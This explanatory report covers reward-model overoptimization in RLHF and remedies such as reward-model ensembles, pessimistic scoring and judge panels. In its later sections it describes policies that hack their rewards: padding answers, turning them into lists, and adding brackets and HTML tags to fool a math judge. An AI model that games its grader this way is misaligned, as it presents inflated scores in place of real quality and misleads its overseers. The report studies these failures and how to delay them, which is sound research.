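# Making proxies robust to optimization through ensembles, pessimism, hidden metrics and revision

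## Proxies, true goals and the point where they part

A proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Schools use exam marks to judge how well educated their pupils are, and a company training a chatbot to give helpful answers uses scores from a second model. The score usually carries some information about the goal, but when someone optimizes for it hard enough, it keeps rising while the goal stalls or gets worse. This report calls that divergence. People try to postpone it by changing the measurement, which can mean combining proxies, scoring cautiously, hiding or randomizing the test, or replacing measures as they stop tracking the goal.

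Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a looser form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that readers have stretched the idea, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. They also quote the social scientist Donald Campbell, whose own law extends the concern from the statistical relationship to the activity being measured. Campbell held that the more a number influences public decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt" the activity it is supposed to track.

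*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask many more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. The count no longer indicates who is learning, and the lessons are worse than before.

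### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

In machine learning, researchers can control how strongly they optimize a proxy and observe the results. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they optimize the language model (the "policy") to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks where a program can check the answer, but it still covers style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

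The human data are mostly pairwise: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard model of such choices. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead in reward means roughly a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself.

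Developers then have two common ways to optimize against the reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in many small steps. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters alone: it draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For either method researchers usually express the pressure as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which despite its name is a different thing from the divergence of proxy and goal. It measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

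KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over outputs y drawn from π.

Zero means that the two policies behave identically. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n a short calculation gives the value. Rank all possible outputs from 0 to 1 by proxy score, so that the starting policy produces every rank u equally often. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners yields

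KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 12,500, the logarithm is 9.43 and the fraction is almost exactly 1, which leaves about 8.4 nats. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went no higher in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* because of the compute required. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took some 700 GPU hours, and each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7.

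The formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the model's true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats. The approximation is good when each output is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. Long free-form answers plausibly meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

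### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Studying how proxies diverge from the true goal with real people would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its output, which they called the gold score, served as the true goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

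The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β governs the bend in the curve that eventually reverses them. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they later tested n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

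Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, which is why Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization pressure between different methods, although it works well within one method.

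The gold model is a stand-in for real goals, and the experiment captures only the mismatch between a proxy and the source of its labels. It does not capture a second mismatch, between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Coste and colleagues reproduced the shape of the curve with openly available models, and they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among human annotators.

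*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the most recent work, examines how the peak depends on the amount of data. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n reached grew like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but the square root was clearly better for the larger ones. The paper's theory explains this slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if quality follows a bell curve, the best of that many answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Ignoring constants, doubling the peak reached with 100 comparisons would take 100 million. Aouad and colleagues have so far tested this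 with a gold model and not with human preferences, but if it carries over, collecting more labels of the same kind is a very slow way to postpone divergence.

### Why proxies fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The first is noise: selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Second, a relationship learned on ordinary cases may not hold for the extreme cases that optimization produces. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point, but a reward model trained only on moderate lengths will keep rewarding length beyond it. Third, a proxy may correlate with the goal without causing it, like the questions in Manheim's classroom, so increasing the proxy does not advance the goal. The fourth is deliberate gaming by someone with other aims. The standard example is the (possibly legendary) bounty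 on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

Not all of these can make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain, Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, half of any apparent improvement is real on average, and more optimization never lowers the expected true score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats noise as the easiest case, one that Bayesian statistics can correct for, and failure at extremes as harder to anticipate because behaviour there changes sharply.

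Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to noise and most of the downturn, the β term, to proxies being used outside their training data. They thought their models were too weak for deliberate gaming. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not separate the causes, and noise may also contribute to the downturn. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the top-scoring options are mostly those with the largest errors, and proxy and goal become negatively correlated among them.

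### What it means to delay divergence

Three quantities show whether a remedy delays divergence: the optimization pressure at which the true score peaks, how far the true score falls afterwards, and the gap between proxy and true score at a given pressure. As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The true score peaks at 1, at a KL divergence of 4 nats (n of about 150), and falls to 0.8 by n = 12,500. If the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, the square root of the KL divergence, it reaches about 3.5 at n = 12,500, which is 2.7 above the true score.

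A remedy can improve one of these three measures and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence to their reinforcement learning, the proxy score at each KL divergence rose but the gold score did not, so the gap widened. The gap is also the easiest of the three to improve superficially, since halving every proxy score would narrow it without changing which answer best-of-n picks. The gap is meaningful only if both scores are on a common scale, so Gao and colleagues recentred and recalibrated their models before comparing them.

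### Changing the measurement, or restraining the optimizer

For people and institutions, Manheim discusses four strategies that make a measure harder to exploit, and each has a price.

Diversification means using several measures to cover parts of the goal that a single measure misses, even if some of the added measures track the goal less well than the original. But each new measure must be checked for loopholes, and the full set is harder to understand. Diversification also doesn't help if one trick defeats every measure. For example, testing more school subjects doesn't stop students from cheating on tests. Secrecy keeps participants from aiming at the measure, as with unseen exam questions. It works only where people understand the goal without being told the measure, and it becomes less effective as they infer from the rewards what is measured. Manheim therefore favours using secret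 measures only once, with new tests each year. Secrecy can also reduce trust, and in some settings the law requires openness.

Randomization leaves the weights or the choice of measure to chance, which reduces the average benefit of gaming. Participants may find it unfair, because rewards no longer match the importance of what they did. Choosing the measure after everyone has acted lets the evaluator spot attempted gaming and discount it. However, it also delays feedback and gives the evaluator discretion, which can lead to corruption. As a compromise, Manheim suggests publishing the full set of measures in advance and deciding afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them, preferably through an uninvolved third party.

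He also advises setting dates to review a measure, since even good measures go wrong as behaviour adapts. Pessimism, which is not on his list, means scoring each option by a low but plausible estimate of its value. Machine-learning researchers often apply it through an ensemble of reward models, as Coste and colleagues did.

Another approach is to limit the optimizer, which Manheim calls "limiting maximization." For example, a company can pay a sales bonus for reaching a target and nothing extra for exceeding it. The counterparts in machine learning are early stopping and penalizing KL divergence, although the penalty can also be read as a kind of pessimism about unfamiliar outputs. Such limits determine where on the gold curve optimization stops, whereas a better measurement would change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues found this for their KL penalty, which affected the gold score in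 the same way as early stopping, though they suspected that the result was sensitive to training settings.

Stopping early takes little effort and works if one knows when to stop. The proxy score can't be used to find that point, because it is still rising when the true goal peaks. Someone has to check the true goal occasionally or use a rule such as the one Aouad and colleagues derive, in which the permitted KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

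## Combining several proxies: averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement

An answer that exploits a quirk of one proxy may score poorly on another, so an obvious precaution is to score every option with several proxies and combine the results. Researchers call the group an ensemble and each proxy a member. In work on language models, the members are often reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting values of some parameters and the order in which the model sees the data.

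Coste and colleagues describe three ways of turning an answer's scores r₁, …, rₖ into a single number:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. To see which errors each rule keeps out, take an answer whose true value is 0 and five members that score it correctly except for the errors in the left-hand column. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are:

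| Errors | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member 10 too high | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| One member 10 too low | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| All members 10 too high | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mean dilutes scattered errors in either direction, but part of every error remains in the combined score. The minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, and this can be a different member for each answer. However, a single harsh member can give a good answer a low combined score. The variance penalty protects against large disagreements but has little effect on small ones. If one of the five scores is b points too high, the combined score changes by b/5 − 0.08b², so an overrating of less than 2.5 points still raises it and a larger one lowers it.

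*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tests the median, which would give 0 in the first two rows, and the mean minus the standard deviation. No rule helps in the last row.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Since only differences between rewards matter, each reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant, and two equally good models may use different ranges. If one member scores answers A and B at 7 and 9, and another scores them at −1 and −2, the minimum is −1 for A and −2 for B. A wins, and the first member has no influence. Centring each member's scores on zero changes them to −1 and 1 for the first member and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. The minimum is now −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B wins, although only the arbitrary constants have changed. These constants can also change the result under a variance penalty, but not under the mean, where B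 is ahead by half a point in both cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during training by adding a small term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. The members' scores still need a similar spread before they are averaged, since a judge that marks from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that marks from 1 to 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each judge's average and divide by a measure of its spread, using data not used in the later search. They warn that a single correction for each judge can leave offsets that vary from prompt to prompt and look like disagreement.

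A common scale also matters when the proxies measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes centring each score r and replacing it with log(1 / (1 + e^−r)) before adding. This function levels off for high scores and keeps falling for low ones, so the sum works like a logical "and". An answer with centred scores of 5 and −5 has the same plain sum as one with two zeros, but its transformed sum is −5.0, compared with −1.4 for the other answer.

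### What averaging removes

How much an average helps depends on how far the members make the same mistakes. Write member j's error as c + uⱼ, where c is an error that all members share and uⱼ is its own, independent of the others. The average error is c plus the average of the uⱼ. The sum of k independent errors has variance k·Var(u), and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k.

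More members shrink only the second part.

Suppose the options' true values have variance 1 and each proxy's error has variance 1, all normally distributed. The optimizer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is about 3.24 for n = 1,000. If the combined proxy's error has variance s², the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's expected score is about 3.24·√(1 + s²). Its expected true value is a fraction 1 / (1 + s²) of that, or about 3.24 / √(1 + s²).

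| Proxies, combined by the mean | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2 | 3.55 | 2.96 |
| Five, half the error variance shared | 0.6 | 4.10 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited number, half shared | 0.5 | 3.97 | 2.65 |

Selecting with a perfect proxy would yield an option worth 3.24. Averaging five proxies with independent errors recovers most of the value lost by using a single imperfect one. But if half the error variance is common to all the proxies, averaging any number of them recovers less than two fifths of that loss.

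If the correlation between their errors is ρ, k proxies are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The five half-shared proxies are equivalent to about 1.7, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 2. Kohli (2026) used this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to estimate that a panel of nine language models from seven families had about 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling near 2.6.

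Afrin and Shihab show that when an optimizer picks the best of K options, the winner's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2s² log K) on average, provided that the errors have no constant offset and tails no thicker than a normal distribution's. When averaging proxies lowers s², the optimizer can choose from more options without raising this bound. The bound is the same for one proxy with 1,000 options, five half-shared proxies with 100,000, an unlimited number of half-shared proxies with a million, and five fully independent proxies with 10¹⁵.

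In this well-behaved setting, the minimum works less well than the mean. With five independent proxies, choosing by the minimum yields an option worth about 2.8, compared with 2.96 for the mean, because the lowest of five scores is a noisier estimate of an option's true value than their average.

### Errors that make the true value fall

Independent normal noise, as in this example, never lowers the expected true value, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from a different kind of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that the true value grows without limit if it has no upper bound and the errors are thin-tailed and independent of it.

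Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which the true value is a standard normal variable. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but for middling ones, with a true value between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is unbiased everywhere, yet selecting harder on it eventually lowers the average true value of the selected options. A direct calculation gives an average true value of 0.74 for options that score above 1 but only 0.34 for those that score above 3, because nearly all options with extreme scores are middling ones with a large error.

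Averaging can fix this. The average of five such proxies with independent errors has an error variance of 0.8 in the middle range. The average true value is 1.05 for options scoring above 1 and 2.06 for those scoring above 3, so stricter selection again raises the average true value. But if the shared part of the error variance is greater than the variance of the true value, which is 1, the highest scorers will still be middling options no matter how many proxies are added.

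Averaging works less well against rare, enormous errors. Suppose each of five proxies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overrating an option by 10 points or more, and the chance of an error of at least x falls off as 1/x³. When the average is 10 points too high, it is usually because one proxy is 50 points too high, which happens about once in 25,000 options. The minimum is 10 points too high only if all five proxies are, which happens once in 10¹⁵ options. This is the best case for the minimum, and it depends entirely on the proxies' errors being independent.

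### The limit of a large ensemble

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues studied how averaging proxies affects a trained policy. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the policy maximizes its average reward minus w times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/w), where r is the answer's reward. If the proxy overrates an answer by ε, this product is too large by a factor of e^(ε/w). For an error of one point, the factor is 2.7 at w = 1, about 150 at w = 0.2 and 22,000 at w = 0.1.

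*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the goal. Because the error enters through e^(ε/w), the paper describes the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/w, which increases as the KL penalty gets weaker. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt causes no loss, because the rescaling cancels it.

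Their theorem on ensembles assumes that one training procedure produces the n members independently. Let r̄ be the score that the procedure gives each answer on average. As n grows, the true reward of the policy optimized for the members' mean approaches that of the policy optimized for r̄, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof has two steps. First, the members' independent deviations from r̄ partly cancel, so their mean is typically 1/√n as far from r̄ as a single member is. Second, when scores are bounded, the true rewards of policies optimized for two different rewards differ by at most a constant times the distance between those rewards.

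For scores between −1 and 1, that constant can be as large as e^(2/w)/w, which is about 7 at w = 1 and almost 5 billion at w = 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees little for any ensemble of practical size when the KL penalty is weak, although real ensembles may do much better than the worst case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test this part of their theory in experiments.

The more serious limitation is that r̄ leads to the right policy only if the members are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero for each answer. Reward models that start from the same base model and learn from the same comparisons are unlikely to meet this condition. If they don't, a larger ensemble converges on the policy for a biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but true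 accuracy still fell late in training.

### Errors that all members share

Taking the minimum, like taking the mean, doesn't remove an error that every ensemble member shares. Suppose every member overrates long answers by b. The minimum score for a long answer is then the true value, plus b, plus the lowest of the individual errors, so it still includes all of b. A variance penalty doesn't correct for b either, because adding b to every score leaves the variance unchanged.

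The cautious rules do help if the members overrate length by different amounts. Suppose that extra words add no value, and that five members add 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points for every 100 extra words. The minimum then gives no reward for length. With λ = 0.5, the penalized score rises for the first 200 extra words and then falls, because the mean grows in proportion to the extra length and the variance grows with the square of that length. If the members instead add between 0.8 and 1.2 points, in steps of 0.1, the minimum still rises by 0.8 points per 100 extra words, and the penalized score rises for the first 5,000 extra words.

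Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in real reward models, which all favoured longer summaries and answers in list form. They argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the cases that are hard to decide, but may underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike the training data.

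Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing computed from the members' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. Any set of scores would be the same if long answers were one point worse than assumed and every member overrated them by one more point. The disagreement between members would also be the same, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a separate judge.

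If a separate judge stands in for the true value, the judge's random errors look like an error shared by the whole ensemble and inflate the estimate of Var(c). Two outside judges solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, because one can then count only the error that appears when the ensemble is compared with each judge. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers.

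## Experiments with ensembles of reward models and panels of judges

How well an ensemble works depends on how much error its members share. Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against divergence in RLHF, with encouraging results. They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

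Coste and colleagues ran everything twice, once with the gold model's labels as they were and once with 25% of them flipped.

### Five seeds against a gold model

In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, the gold score didn't fall under the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fall was hard to produce at these values of n even with a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

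At the largest n, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With flipped labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts under all three rules. With larger proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

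The fall in gold score was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalizing their variance made the fall smaller but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it while barely reducing the gold score the policy reached. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The ensembles with the small penalty were still stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

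Caution seems to have helped by steering the policy away from answers that some members overrated and others didn't. With flipped labels, the variance among the five members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. A developer couldn't have avoided such answers by using validation loss to pick one member in advance, since the member with the worst loss was robust while others with better losses were not. An ensemble of four did about as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse.

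The sample answers illustrate that the gold score is itself a proxy. When a prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model produced a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the two cautious rules gave shorter answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

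### Human preferences and separate pretraining

An earlier experiment had cast doubt on ensembles of this kind. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement among reward models to choose which pairs of summaries to show to human labellers. Picking the pairs with the most disagreement worked no better than picking at random. They then had another model supply the labels, so that they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model.

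Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per size. They could then build ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they trained the reward models on human preferences. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data.

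When the largest proxies were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the summary picked by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the policy's ordinary output 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which was usually the best way to combine them or close to it. Using the minimum instead gave 88.3% with different pretraining seeds.

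The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average scores of the assistant's answers for the smallest proxies, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' scores.

| Weight of KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

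The penalty weakens down the table, and the policy moves further from its starting point. At a penalty of 0.05, the single reward model is past its peak, while the ensemble with different pretraining seeds is still improving. At 0.025 all three have fallen, so the ensembles delayed divergence but did not prevent it. With proxies of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not fall in the range tested.

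Even so, average scores can hide flaws, so Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected the outputs. Only about 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data were lists, and people chose them no more often than they rejected them. After training, about half of the answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left less room for mistakes. The members of these ensembles had different pretraining seeds, but they all rewarded the flaws.

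### Why the two experiments disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Much of this difference comes from how each group defined success. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the outcome. If the gold model scores long answers higher, a proxy that learns to do the same has made no error. The remaining errors come from small models, limited data and flipped labels. These errors probably depend a good deal on each model's seed, so an ensemble can catch many of them.

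Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models learned from human preferences, and a slight preference for longer summaries became a strong one during optimization. Their results also depended on the evaluator. They found more cases of quality falling under reinforcement learning when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, than when they used the evaluator trained on that data.

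Eisenstein and colleagues also optimized for longer, training every policy for 20,000 steps, compared with Coste and colleagues' usual 3,000. Still, the findings are fairly similar. Coste and colleagues also saw the gold score fall in reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty, and both groups found cautious rules somewhat useful when the proxies were small. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation had a slight advantage only with the smallest reward models on summaries. They take this as a sign that individual errors matter more in that setting. Coste and colleagues' proxies were even smaller and were often trained on noisy labels.

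Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ensembles that need less. One approach averages the parameters of several reward models into a single weight-averaged reward model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work used only members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which are less diverse than members pretrained separately.

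### Language models that grade against rubrics

By 2026 much of the research on open-ended tasks had moved from reward models to rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", for one prompt. A general-purpose language model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria marked in the answer's favour.

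A policy can exploit such a grader too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a crude example from school mathematics, where a small language model judged answers in place of an exact check. The judge's scores rose sharply while the policy's accuracy peaked early, and the policy began to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

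*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes with better graders and harder questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) to supply the reward in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. They used a reference panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only for evaluation. On the model's answers before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

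Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

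Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, therefore, most of the policy's gain in reward came from credit that no panel member would have given. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers, but their exploitation rate under the weak grader rose just as much.

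Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's judgments. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

Some of the 15–21% exploitation that remained under the strong grader may be the panel's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much chance affects training.

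Under the weak grader, the training reward was still at its highest near the end of training, so it could not be used to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. While training is working, the policy becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric, so the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. Under the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Developers could use this measure to decide when to stop training without running a panel.

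### A correct grade on an incomplete rubric

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with those it gave before training. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they were not.

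The judges without a rubric rated the trained policy about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. Average answer length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing everything that could make it misleading or bloated.

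These figures don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without a rubric preferred the earlier version on 57% of prompts with a majority verdict, compared with 82% before. Mahmoud and colleagues link this weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics and these judges didn't see them, so the difference must come from the prompts and answers. Answers to the HealthBench prompts had also grown less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

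### A judge ensemble inside training

Mahmoud and colleagues kept their panel out of training, but others have used several verdicts as the reward. *ZeroGUI*, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes, trains agents to operate graphical interfaces. It queries a judge several times about screenshots of the agent's work and requires a unanimous verdict, so fewer failures pass as successes. Repeated queries can filter out a judge's random mistakes, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

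*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles of two different language models as judges. A policy with 4 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Each judge read the rubric and rated the whole answer. Liu and colleagues modified the plain average of the two ratings in two ways.

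The first change weights each judge by its confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and these probabilities give an average rating and a variance. The judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 5 and the other is split evenly between 3 and 5. The second judge's average is 4 with a variance of 1, so it gets half the weight of the first, and the combined rating is 4.67 instead of the unweighted 4.5.

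The second change excludes answers on which the judges disagree strongly, which in the medical runs means by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Each excluded answer receives the average reward of the other answers in its group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

The table shows the results on the English part of HealthBench.

| Source of the training reward | Score |
|---|---|
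| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements excluded | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
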